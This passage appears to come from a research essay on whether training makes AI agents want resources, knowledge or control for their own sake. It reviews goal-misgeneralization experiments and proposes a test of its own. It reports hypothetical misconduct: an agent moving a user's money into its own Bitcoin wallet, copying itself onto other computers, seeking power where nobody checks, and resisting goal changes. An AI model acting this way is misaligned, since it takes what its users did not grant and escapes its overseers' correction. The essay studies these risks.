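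These results show that a search for fitness can turn a useful means into an end, but they are weaker evidence that broad usefulness is the reason. Opening boxes was useful in every environment, but it served only one end, eating. The researchers also didn't vary the number of environments in which a means was useful. They could have added a lever that opened boxes in only half of the environments, then checked whether the best reward function gave less reward for pulling it than for opening a box by hand.

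The advantage of rewarding a means also depends on the agent's limitations. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels's argument that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, because it could work out for itself when to eat or explore. Agents with short lives and poor models of the world do better if they want some of the means directly.

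In the experiment with the boxes, a high starting value wouldn't have been a good substitute for a reward. The agents got no food for 10,000 steps, and that experience would have lowered the value too soon unless it started out large enough to last that long. If evolution faced similar problems, we should expect it to have made some broadly useful means innately rewarding, as Byrnes thinks it did with status.

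### Wanting to know

Of the three desires, the one for knowledge has the best evidence of being inborn. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

Most psychologists who once thought that animals must learn to like exploring because it leads to food or safety gave up that view, for two reasons that Singh and colleagues describe. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to connect exploring with anything else they need. Exploring also stays attractive when it leads to nothing else, unlike most learned rewards, so curiosity passes the persistence test.

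Monkeys also want information that they can't use. In an experiment that Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka published in 2009, monkeys chose to find out in advance what reward was coming, although knowing couldn't change it. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) says that monkeys will even give up some juice for such information, and that people will risk an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works.

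These results alone don't show that the desire is inborn. Knowing what is coming is nearly always useful outside the laboratory, so a monkey could have learned to want such information in general and kept wanting it in the experiment. Infants' behaviour is harder to explain this way.

Cannell mostly agreed that curiosity is inborn, but he also described it as a subgoal of empowerment and suggested that it could come from a general desire for options. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents in mazes of about a hundred locations and gave each agent one of six built-in rewards. Agents rewarded for a mixture of novelty and information performed close to the best in every kind of maze, both at exploring and at finding outside rewards.

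The agents that sought options explored badly. They had no evidence that an unfamiliar area would give them any control, so they stayed where they knew their way around. When the researchers gave them a complete map, they spent most of their time in the room with the most routes to other places. Gruaz and colleagues caution that researchers originally intended empowerment for seeking control, and usually assumed that the agent already knew how its world worked. A baby doesn't know how its world works, so a desire for options might keep it from finding out what its options are, unless it also wanted information.

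People also like getting better at things, which psychologists call the need for competence. Competence is just as broadly useful. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues had 175 people play alchemists in an online game. The players repeatedly chose a potion to work on and guessed its recipe, with no outside reward for succeeding.

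In the game, a potion with two ingredients had 12 possible recipes. A player who had tried six without success had made no visible progress but had ruled out half the recipes. This hidden progress was a better predictor of which potions people chose than visible improvement was, though players differed in their strategies. The recipes were of no use outside the game, but the players may have learned elsewhere that it is useful to continue with a problem they are close to solving.

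Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, argue that this need may be several different needs. People may want to see their actions have an effect, to use a skill, to do a task well, or to become more skilled. They match each need to rewards that AI researchers have already built. One reward depends on how much an agent's action changes what it observes, and shrinks as the result becomes familiar.

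Becoming more skilled is plainly useful for many later ends. The usefulness of seeing an effect is less obvious. A baby who shakes a rattle is finding out what it can control, but the people in Hsee's experiments who repeated an action because it made an annoying sound had nothing to find out. They could have been responding to a reward that is most useful in infancy and persists into adulthood.

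### Wanting respect

*Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research on whether people want status for its own sake. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others, which is different from power or wealth. People's well-being, self-esteem and health seem to depend on their status. People also prefer social settings that offer them more status, and react strongly to threats to it. Anderson and colleagues found the desire for status in people of different cultures, ages, genders and personalities, and concluded that it is fundamental.

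There is good evidence that nearly everyone wants status, but weaker evidence that the desire is inborn. Status is useful in every society, so people everywhere could learn to want it. People everywhere also make containers to carry water, but few people think the desire for containers is inborn. Status makes people happier and healthier, but we would expect that of any effective means, whether or not the desire for it is inborn.

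The review rejected the idea that people want status only to belong, but status helps with many other things. To rule out all of its uses, researchers would need to test whether people still care about the respect of strangers who can do nothing for them and whom they will never meet again. Even if they do, they might be applying a rule they learned among friends and colleagues.

An inborn desire for status is at least possible, because status is old. Many other animals live in hierarchies, and in primates an individual's rank predicts much that matters for survival and reproduction. Natural selection has had enough time to produce such a desire, and the benefits of high rank have been large. This makes Byrnes's explanation plausible despite the lack of direct evidence.

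### Power over others, or freedom from them?

Power can mean influence over other people or autonomy, which is freedom from their influence. In nine studies from Europe, the United States and India, people's sense of autonomy predicted their desire for power, while their sense of influence did not. Their desire for power fell when they gained autonomy, but not when they gained influence over others.

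This resembles a persistence test in reverse, because the researchers directly supplied what power leads to rather than taking it away. People then wanted power less, so they seem to have wanted influence over others mostly as a means to running their own lives.

Power may not be a very good means to autonomy. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined data from several hundred people. Those who lacked autonomy tended to lack influence too, but those with more influence did not have more autonomy. A manager may have a staff of fifty and still spend the whole day answering to other people. Someone who seeks promotion to gain autonomy could therefore keep getting promoted and never feel free. An observer might wrongly conclude that they want power for its own sake.

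Autonomy is more likely to be what people want for its own sake. Economists have found that people like to make decisions themselves even when this doesn't earn them more, although some may do so because they overestimate how much they can control. *Power and Choice*, a paper in social psychology, argues that power over others and a choice of what to do both satisfy a need for personal control. If so, people who lack one should want more of the other.

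Personal control is close to what Cannell means by empowerment, so his theory explains the desire for power better than it explains curiosity. But these studies don't show whether people are born wanting control, because anyone old enough to take part has had years to learn how useful it is.

### Money and machines

Byrnes and Cannell both treat money as something people learn to want. Byrnes wrote that he likes having money because he has used it to get many other things he likes, not because of any inborn drive. Cannell thought people quickly learn how useful it is. Money is too recent for people to have evolved an inborn drive for it, so it is a better test case than knowledge for whether people learn to love what is broadly useful.

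AI training has a counterpart to each of the three explanations. The reward function, which developers choose, takes the place of evolved drives. Credit assignment gives the AI learned values. A capable model can also work out that information or access would help with its task. Byrnes expects that a thousand different reward functions could produce AIs with a thousand very different sets of desires, though they might all behave alike for a while because of instrumental convergence.

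Human curiosity is therefore weak evidence that an AI trained on many tasks would learn to want information for its own sake. If people are born curious, an AI might be curious only if developers included curiosity in its reward. They have a reason to, since the simulated bird ate almost four hundred times as many worms when its reward favoured novelty. They might also include it by accident. A developer who tries many reward functions and keeps whichever produces the best agents across a range of tasks is doing much the same search as Singh and colleagues. The chosen function could reward a broadly useful means that nobody meant the agent to care about.

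A desire should at least be easier to trace to its source in an AI than in a child, because developers can often inspect the reward function they used, while nobody can inspect a child's. If the function rewards only finished tasks, and the agent still collects access it knows it can't use, then the desire didn't come from a reward for access. It must have come from what the agent learned in training, including anything it absorbed from human writing before the rewards began.

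## Why might a trained AI come to want resources, knowledge or control for themselves?

Some AI researchers expect training to produce desires of this kind even if no reward function refers to them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a future AI that first learns to predict text and other data, then a wide range of computer tasks from rewards based on human feedback. They count an outcome as one of the AI's goals if the AI consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to that outcome. In a note, they add that on a strict reading of "consistently", the AI has to pursue the goal even when it isn't useful for anything else, which is close to the persistence test.

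Their main rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, the more consistently a goal goes with reward, the more likely an AI is to learn it. An unwanted goal can go with reward because human raters make the same mistake in many tasks, such as rewarding answers that are convincing but false. The goal can also be about how reward is given, such as raising the number a supervisor records. Or it can be about a feature of the tasks that tends to accompany reward, though nobody meant to reward it.

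"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" suggests that an AI could learn to want resources because having them happened to go along with reward during training. Training on more varied tasks would break many accidental links of this kind. But many real tasks require an AI to acquire resources, so training might keep strengthening a goal of acquiring them. The paper compares this with the way people evolved to want social approval.

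Ngo calls goals of this kind "convergent final goals" and expects them to include curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiles of resources. These goals overlap with Bostrom's list of useful means, and Ngo and colleagues say the overlap is not accidental. Whatever helps an AI earn reward on many training tasks will probably help it achieve many aims afterwards, for much the same reasons.

### The argument in steps

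We can break the argument into five claims:

1. An AI tends to learn the goals that go most consistently with reward.
2. Training on varied tasks removes most accidental links between goals and reward.
3. Many tasks require resources, so the link between resources and reward remains.
4. The AI learns a goal of acquiring resources, and not just the skill of acquiring them when a task requires it.
5. It keeps this goal in new situations, including ones where resources are no use to it.

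All five are empirical. The theorems about POWER make it plausible that resources help with many tasks, but they can't establish what an actual training run rewards or what an AI learns from it.

An example with invented numbers shows how varied training environments could favor broadly useful means. Suppose 1,000 accidental features, such as moving up and to the right, each go with reward in half of all training environments, while five broadly useful means each go with reward in 95% of them. In a single environment, about 500 accidental features and about five useful means will go with reward. After ten unrelated environments, we would expect only about one accidental feature to have gone with reward every time, but about three of the useful means. The useful means would therefore grow from about 1% of the features that always went with reward to about three quarters.

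This is a good argument for the breadth hypothesis, because the candidate goals that survive are the ones that go with reward across many environments. But the goal of finishing the assigned task also survives, since it goes with reward in every environment if the rewards are accurate. Pleasing the grader goes with reward even if the rewards are inaccurate. By the same rule of thumb, an AI should learn either of these goals more readily than a goal of acquiring resources.

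Ngo and colleagues can accept this, since they expect an AI to learn several goals at once. They also say that a goal doesn't have to be rewarded every time, because the AI could learn it along with a few narrow exceptions. The shared-weight model does this when a means fails in one context out of many. But if a means is often available and useless, the exceptions dominate.

There is some experimental support for the idea that a skill can become a goal. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, even though it couldn't use most of them.

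The agent may not have understood that the spare keys were useless, so it didn't clearly pass the persistence test. Keys also had only one use, so if they did become an end for this agent, it was because they had always accompanied reward, not because they were useful for many things.

Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT as evidence that goals carry over to new situations. This OpenAI model learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. In this case, the developers wanted the behaviour that carried over.

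### Power "just in case"

Alex Turner makes a similar argument about power on his website, TurnTrout. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will repeatedly strengthen the parts of the network that gain it. Turner thinks those parts will probably seek power for the AI itself, not only for its user. In his summary on the Alignment Forum, he gives this only "a decent chance".

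In Turner's mild example, an agent reserves a little more computing time than its experiments need, just in case. It might also move some of the money it makes for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. In his dangerous example, the agent pays to run a copy of itself on other computers and explains that this will help it serve the user without interruption. The agent needn't have a secret long-term plan to do this, and it may even care about people.

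Turner compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Raters approve of agreeable answers in many tasks, and he suggests that training on this approval produced a general habit of flattery. The comparison makes it more believable that a habit can spread across tasks. But raters reward flattery directly, whereas an agent that gains computing time earns no reward until it finishes the task. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a means can become an end by being useful.

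Ordinary feedback may not help developers prevent an agent from wanting power for its own sake. An agent that gains power only to complete its task takes the same steps as one that wants power for its own sake, so rewarding those steps could strengthen either motive. Turner would therefore like to base some of the feedback on activity inside the network, where the two motives might look different.

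### One possibility among several

In *What goals will AIs have?*, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discuss Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do the work of a human research engineer and was trained on a wide variety of tasks. Among the kinds of goals they say it might have are proxies, which are things that correlated with reward in training. They count broadly useful means as a special case of proxies.

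They give three examples. Learning important things is often useful, so Agent-3 might become curious. Resources are often useful, so it might want to accumulate them. And an agent that keeps repeating itself is often stuck, so it might develop something like boredom.

Their own objection is that such goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". An AI could come to want many other things instead. If Agent-3 had played thousands of computer games, for example, it might want to make any score go up. Someone could then distract it from its work by adding a score counter to its chat program.

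A proponent could answer with the calculation about the ten environments, in which narrow proxies are far more numerous at first but varied training eliminates them faster. The score counter shows the limits of this answer, because thousands of games can differ in almost every way and still all have scores. Developers tend to build their training environments alike, so an accidental feature may accompany reward about as consistently as a useful means does.

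Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who worked on the list, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. More than one kind could feature prominently, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its written principles say | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
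| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including broadly useful means | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

We can't tell from the row for proxies how likely they thought it was that Agent-3 would want resources or knowledge for their own sake, because the row also covers things like score counters. One reader commented that grouping the two seemed unnatural. The grouping is particularly unhelpful for testing the breadth hypothesis, which predicts that an AI will come to want resources more readily than high scores.

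All three also gave at least an 80% probability that Agent-3 would have different goals in different circumstances. If so, Agent-3 might hoard computing time when running experiments but show no interest in it when answering questions.

### Curious behaviour without curiosity

The main counterargument is that an AI can use a means very well without coming to like it. Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes three things people call "curiosity": the behaviour of investigating what you don't understand, the drive evolution gave us to do so, and our valuing of discovery for its own sake. A capable AI will need the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will need the drive or value discovery for its own sake.

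Like Bostrom, Soares thinks an AI can seek survival just as a means to its goals. An AI that is trying to fetch coffee can avoid trucks just because it couldn't fetch the coffee if one hit it.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that an agent could estimate the value of information instead of having a drive to be curious. That value is how much better the agent expects to do if it finds something out first.

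Suppose an agent has one chance to repair a program, and a successful repair is worth 10. There is a 70% chance that the fault is in one file and a 30% chance that it is in another. If the agent repairs the likelier file, it gets 7 on average. If it first reads a log that shows where the fault is, it gets 10. The log is therefore worth 3 to the agent, even if the agent doesn't enjoy reading logs, and the agent should read it if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 3. An agent that was already 99% sure which file had the fault would gain only 0.1 from the log.

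This seems to leave out information that proves useful in ways nobody expected. Someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity might find buried treasure. The supplement argues that a planner could notice that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, make a policy of investigating them when that takes little effort, and revise the policy as it learned more. Human curiosity adapts slowly, and the mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

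Soares is right that good behaviour doesn't require a matching desire, but Ngo and Turner claim only that training may leave an AI wanting resources for their own sake, whether or not it needs to. Similarly, Allport's musician came to love his instrument, though he could have avoided another rebuke without loving it.

The supplement says that language models may come to value some of their instrumental strategies for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own desires about information. It also describes a hypothetical AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because this was once useful for another goal, which the AI has since outgrown. In that example a means has become an end, though using memory elegantly isn't useful for an especially wide range of goals.

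### Before the AI can plan

One reader accepted that a superintelligent AI could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked Soares, "how do you get there?" The reader thought adding a curiosity drive to an AI's rewards was so effective that developers would have to make a special effort to do without it. The simulated bird supports this, but its curiosity was built into its reward, so the bird didn't learn to value novelty by finding novelty useful.

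A learned desire to read logs is also more plausible because reward can strengthen the tendency to read them before the agent can calculate what they are worth. Early in training, the agent doesn't know what logs contain or how much reward a repair brings. Once it can do the calculation, the tendency and the calculation will lead to the same actions in most training tasks, so training will do little to remove the tendency.

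A rule such as "get money when you can" also saves a planner work, and it saves the most when the means is broadly useful. Suppose a log is worth 3 points in half of all tasks and nothing in the others. Reading it takes 0.2 points of effort, and working out whether to read it takes 0.5. An agent that reads every log gains 1.3 points per task on average, while one that does the calculation each time gains only 0.9. If the log were useful in just one task in twenty, the agent would do best to ignore logs.

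*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training may favour simple drives tied to particular contexts because they are faster than reasoning from a long-term goal. But speed alone doesn't explain why a habit of reading logs would turn into a desire to have read them.

Another reader defended Soares by arguing that AIs have less use for curiosity than animals do. Kittens have to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into them, whereas a company could copy one trained network into every robot cat it makes. A large group of AIs that shared their experience could explore without any of them being curious. Each could act on one fixed theory of the world until it succeeded or failed, and the rest could learn from the result.

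If that is right, curiosity may be a poor guide to what AIs will want, but the argument applies less to resources. Copying a network doesn't create more computing time, so each copy still has to get some.

An AI might also get rid of such a desire later. According to the supplement, an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a calculation, because the calculation wastes less effort. But the supplement also describes an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and refuses to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued knowledge for its own sake could refuse in the same way, because it would learn less if it valued knowledge only as a means. We should therefore expect an AI to give up a habit more willingly than something it values for its own sake.

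### Simplicity and written principles

A tendency to learn simple goals could lead a trained AI either to follow instructions more broadly or to want resources for themselves. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals with fewer conditions may be easier for a network to represent, so "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, "get resources" is simpler than "get resources when the task requires them".

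But an AI that wants to finish its tasks and can plan will get resources whenever it needs them. Also wanting resources for themselves makes the AI more complicated without making it more successful, and will sometimes lead it to waste time getting resources it doesn't need. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes wanting reward as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, so this goal may also be simpler than wanting resources.

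Kokotajlo and colleagues raise a more general problem. If an AI expects that doing well in training will help it achieve its goals later, almost any long-term goal will give it a reason to do well. Training would then not particularly favour the goal of gaining resources, and the AI might end up with whichever goal was simplest or most natural for it.

Nobody can yet reliably predict which goals an AI will learn from training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right corner. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe predicting such results as more of an art than a science.

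Developers also train AIs towards written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its models. They could include a rule against acquiring more access or computing time than a task requires, and give less reward to an AI that broke it. If they enforced the rule well, gathering spare resources would no longer correlate with reward, and the argument would fail at its third claim. Written principles may also help by making the intended goals prominent in what the AI learns about itself. *The behavioral selection model* also points out that developers test their models before release and can change the training if they dislike what they find.

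Principles against seeking power are hard to enforce. Ngo and colleagues warn that seeking power often produces results that earn reward, so penalties could teach an AI to seek it discreetly or where nobody is checking. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect some principles to be easier to train than others. A grader can easily check whether a program runs, but may have trouble judging how much access the agent needed. The AI could also learn to interpret a principle in whatever way interferes least with its work, as an employee might with a rule about expenses. In the table, Kokotajlo rates a distorted version of the developers' principles or intentions as the most likely kind of goal.

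Even so, training towards principles could affect the kind of goals an AI has. One commenter suggested that the usual argument about useful means might apply to AIs that want to bring about certain outcomes, but not to AIs that mainly try to act in certain ways, such as honestly. An AI that tried to be modest in what it took would have less reason to gather resources.

### Does the difference matter?

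The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on Turner's *Intrinsic power seeking*, doubted that broad usefulness turns a means into an end. Branwen argued that an agent that has to cope with many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and reserve extra computing time, much as people buy insurance. Even if the part of the network that does this has no information about its purpose, the same is true of the muscles of someone reaching for a cup, and we still say that the person moved in order to get a drink. According to another participant's paraphrase, Turner replied that the agent he has in mind seeks power without doing so as part of a larger plan.

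Whether an AI wants resources as a means or for their own sake should affect what it does when its task ends. Ngo and colleagues note that an AI that wants only to fetch a coffee has a reason to survive only until it has fetched it. Similarly, an agent that wants computing time only to repair a program can release it once the program works. If its developers successfully give it a different goal, it will want whatever resources the new goal requires, which may be none. An agent that wants computing time for its own sake will try to keep it after the repair, and changing its other goals won't remove that desire.

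An AI that wants resources only as a means isn't necessarily safe. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, its task never ends. It also has a reason to resist having that goal changed, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Another AI could want resources for their own sake, but so mildly that it only wasted a little computing time. Whether an AI wants resources as a means or for their own sake matters most when its task is limited, because an AI that wants them only as a means could stop once the task was done.

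*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that the difference may hardly show until training is over. Turner predicted that AI systems built within three years would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they would seek power in ways that didn't seem to belong to a larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true, and that the ordinary usefulness of power explained them.

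A persistence test could help to decide between them. The tester would offer an agent access that it knows it can never use, and accepting would slightly lower the agent's score on the task.

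## What would training on many different goals show?

People in experiments on money have already spent years learning what it buys. An artificial agent can start without that history, so an experimenter can decide how many goals a means will serve during training and then make that means useless.

### Too many keys

The experiment with surplus keys that Ngo and colleagues cite did this for a means with one use, since the keys only open chests. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests. They trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the detour delayed the reward.

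Sometimes an agent tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the game. That looks more like a response to the sight of a key than a desire for keys it could use.

Keys had only one use, so broad usefulness wasn't necessary for this effect. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents chased keys because they came across keys more often than rewards. Their explanation is closer to the rival ones based on frequency and timing.

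Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game to test how often agents had to encounter surplus keys in training before they stopped collecting too many. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. When levels were drawn at random, agents still collected too many keys unless at least about one level in ten had a surplus.

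They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have more keys than the agent needs. Even an agent that fails those levels completely loses only 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may never correct such an agent.

One remedy is to train the agent mostly on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. The most flexible version of this method worked with exact best scores, even if only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys. But it did worse than choosing levels at random when the best scores were estimated from the agent's own past results. The agent had hardly ever done well on levels with few chests, so the estimates for those levels were too low to reveal its failures.

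In CoinRun, much less variety was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to go for the coin if 2% of training levels had it in a random place. A related paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents that had only seen coins in the last fifth of a level learned to follow coins anywhere. But training on a great many different mazes did little for the original agents, because keys were scarce in all of them and the agents never learned what to do with a surplus.

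### Agents that are told their goal

A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of its goal at the start of each task and trains on many different goals. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example. The agent trained on about 700,000 games in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and goals to pursue in them. XLand builds each goal from simple relations, such as being near, seeing or holding something, and joins them with "and" or "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

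Finding objects, moving them and watching the other player are useful means in many of these games. The agent also learned to experiment. When it didn't know how to arrange some cubes, it kept shuffling them until the arrangement matched its goal. Stooke and colleagues report that it seeks out another player for information "irrespective of its goal". If "its" refers to the agent, the agent could be starting to value information for its own sake. It could also just be following a good rule, since another player can interfere with almost anything.

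We can't tell which from XLand, because its training rewarded some of these means directly. Holding an object is a means in one game and the goal in another. In the first two rounds of training, agents also earned reward for reaching a goal, undoing it and reaching it again, which encouraged them to interfere with things whether or not this was useful. Later agents began by imitating these earlier ones. A filter also removed games in which random actions did well, and probably removed many games in which exploring was useless.

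In the most relevant test, researchers changed the goal partway through a game. The agents had never experienced this in training, yet they scored almost exactly as well as agents whose memory was wiped when the goal changed. So the agents seem to have dropped the old goal when they received a new one. But the test measured only their scores, so an agent could have switched goals promptly and still picked up a few objects it didn't need.

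In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent, AdA, has to discover them by trial and error. The pool held 25 billion tasks. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier attempts, although its weights no longer change after training.

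Information about the rules is useful in every task that hides them. In one such task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, and on later attempts it went straight to the right objects. This looks like treating information as a means, because the agent stopped experimenting once it had nothing more to learn. However, experimenting took time that it could have spent earning reward, so a weak preference for information in itself might not have shown in its behavior. A better test would use tasks that display all the rules from the start, and count how often AdA experiments when doing so doesn't reduce its reward. There seems to be no such published test for either system.

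By contrast, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) rewarded agents for having control over their future, not for reaching any particular goal. In the survival game Crafter, they gathered many different materials, made tools and learned to dodge enemies. Control was the end because the researchers made it the reward, and the materials were a means to it. Someone who only watched the agents might wrongly conclude that they sought resources for their own sake.

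By 2026, language-model agents were also being trained on many kinds of task, and they could take almost any goal as a written instruction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, would pick up a useless key. The model had to move through a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

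In another version, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key. The model picked up the key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it associates keys with making progress in games. If so, it may have learned this from text about games rather than from needing keys for many goals. Nobody controlled how many uses keys had in its training, so this experiment can't test the breadth hypothesis either.

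### Red crosses and red diamonds

Brown and Young (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most then trained on a second object, which might share the first one's colour or shape. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

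The agents valued red more when both training objects were red than when only the second was. They also valued the second object's shape much less than they would have without the earlier training. Features that appeared only in the first object kept much of their value. Agents trained on more features went after more kinds of object.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model much like the one with a shared weight. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training changes those values until the training object reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1, every value starts at zero, and the agent learns about colours and shapes equally fast:

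| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The red diamond is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, so red and diamond gain 0.25 each. The red cross was already at its target value, so using it again in the second stage would have left red at 0.5. In this model, then, a shared feature gains value when the goals vary but not when the same goal is repeated.

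Eight of the 108 agents trained on the same object twice. Comparing them with agents that trained on two different red objects would show whether real networks behave like the model.

This supports one step of the breadth hypothesis, that value can build up in whatever several goals have in common. But redness was part of what the agents were looking for, not a means of getting it. They also had at most two goals, one after the other, and nobody told them which goal they had, so they couldn't learn to check it.

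### Two opposed predictions

Training an agent on many different goals could make it value a means, such as computing time, for its own sake, because credit assignment would reinforce pursuing that means in nearly every task. The agent might then seek computing time whatever its instructions are.

Training on diverse goals could also teach an agent to check its goal before acting. A goal-conditioned agent fails most of its tasks if it ignores the description of its goal, so it has to learn to act on that description. It may then easily learn to check whether a goal requires computing time. The agents that coped with a sudden change of goal in XLand make this more believable.

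I think the outcome depends less on the number of goals than on how many points an agent loses, on average, by fetching a means it doesn't need. Suppose a detour to fetch the means lowers the score by 0.1 points. If the means is useless for half of all goals, an agent that always fetches it wastes an average of 0.05 points per task, and training has a fair chance of correcting this. If the means is useless for one goal in a hundred, the average waste is only 0.001 points, and adding a thousand more goals that all require the means would make it even smaller. The first prediction is therefore most plausible for means that almost every goal requires and that are easy to get.

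### An experiment with four tokens

To separate the number of goals from their share, and both from the amount of reward, we could train an agent on 39 goals in a simple grid world. The agent reads its goal at the start of each task, and each task contains one of four kinds of token:

| Token | Goals in which it appears | Goals it helps with | Rewarded uses per goal it helps with | Total rewarded uses | General value in the shared-weight model |
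|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| Moon | 12 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.92 |
| Leaf | 2 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.33 |
| Shell | 24 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.48 |

Every token leads to the same total reward after the same delay. Stars and moons are useful whenever they appear, and leaves and shells are useful half the time. The last column gives k/(n + 1) from before. It predicts that an agent will value moons most, and that it will value shells slightly less than stars, even though shells help with twelve goals and stars help with one.

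Brown and Young found that their agents responded to crosses more strongly than to any other shape, so the picture used for each role should vary between agents. A fifth token, which appears in training but never helps, would show how often agents pick things up for no reason.

The test would use new goals for which all the tokens are useless. In some tasks, a token would lie on one of two equally short routes, as in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues. In others, reaching the token would require a detour of one step, then two, then five, until the agent stopped collecting it. The longest detour the agent accepted would be a rough measure of the token's value to it. In a final set of tasks, picking up the token would make the agent fail.

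As in any persistence test, the agent has to know that the token is useless. Giving it several attempts at the same task, as in AdA, would let an agent with a memory find this out for itself.

Running the test on both agents that plan and agents that don't would help. An agent that doesn't plan may pick up a moon out of habit. A planner that takes a detour to get a moon, even though its model of the world correctly predicts that the moon will achieve nothing, gives much better evidence of wanting moons. But the planner must judge its plans by what it has learned to value, because a planner programmed to score plans only by the assigned goal can't show a desire for anything else. Ngo and colleagues point out that when a planner's learned reward is wrong, a better model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. A better model should therefore reduce the pursuit of useless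 moons if the agent was confused, but not if it wants them.

The experimenter should also compare agents with fixed weights, which may keep out-of-date values, with agents that are still learning. If the value was only a prediction of reward, a learning agent should come to pursue moons no more than it pursues the fifth token. If its pursuit of moons levels off above that, the moon may have become an end. Picking up tokens in this comparison should not reduce the agent's reward. Otherwise, further training would penalise the agent for taking them and could remove a real desire.

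An agent can learn without reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without being told what earned reward there, and learned to go for the coin instead of the end of the level. A similar agent might work out that moons are useless just by seeing more of the new tasks.

An agent's behavior can also differ from its predictions, so the experimenter should measure both. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's value function was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. When they made it possible to walk through the wall, the agent kept going all 114 times it got there.

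### Reading the results

If broad usefulness is enough to turn a means into an end, agents of every type should keep taking both moons and shells after they know that both are useless. This version of the hypothesis would be refuted if even one type of agent learned to use moons well but ignored them once it knew they were useless.

If breadth makes a means more likely to become an end, agents should accept longer detours for moons than for stars. This comparison matters most because the two tokens have brought the same reward equally often and differ only in how many goals they served. If agents treat them alike, the frequency of reward explains the attachment and the variety of goals adds nothing. If agents prefer moons to stars but value shells no more than stars, the share of goals matters more than the number.

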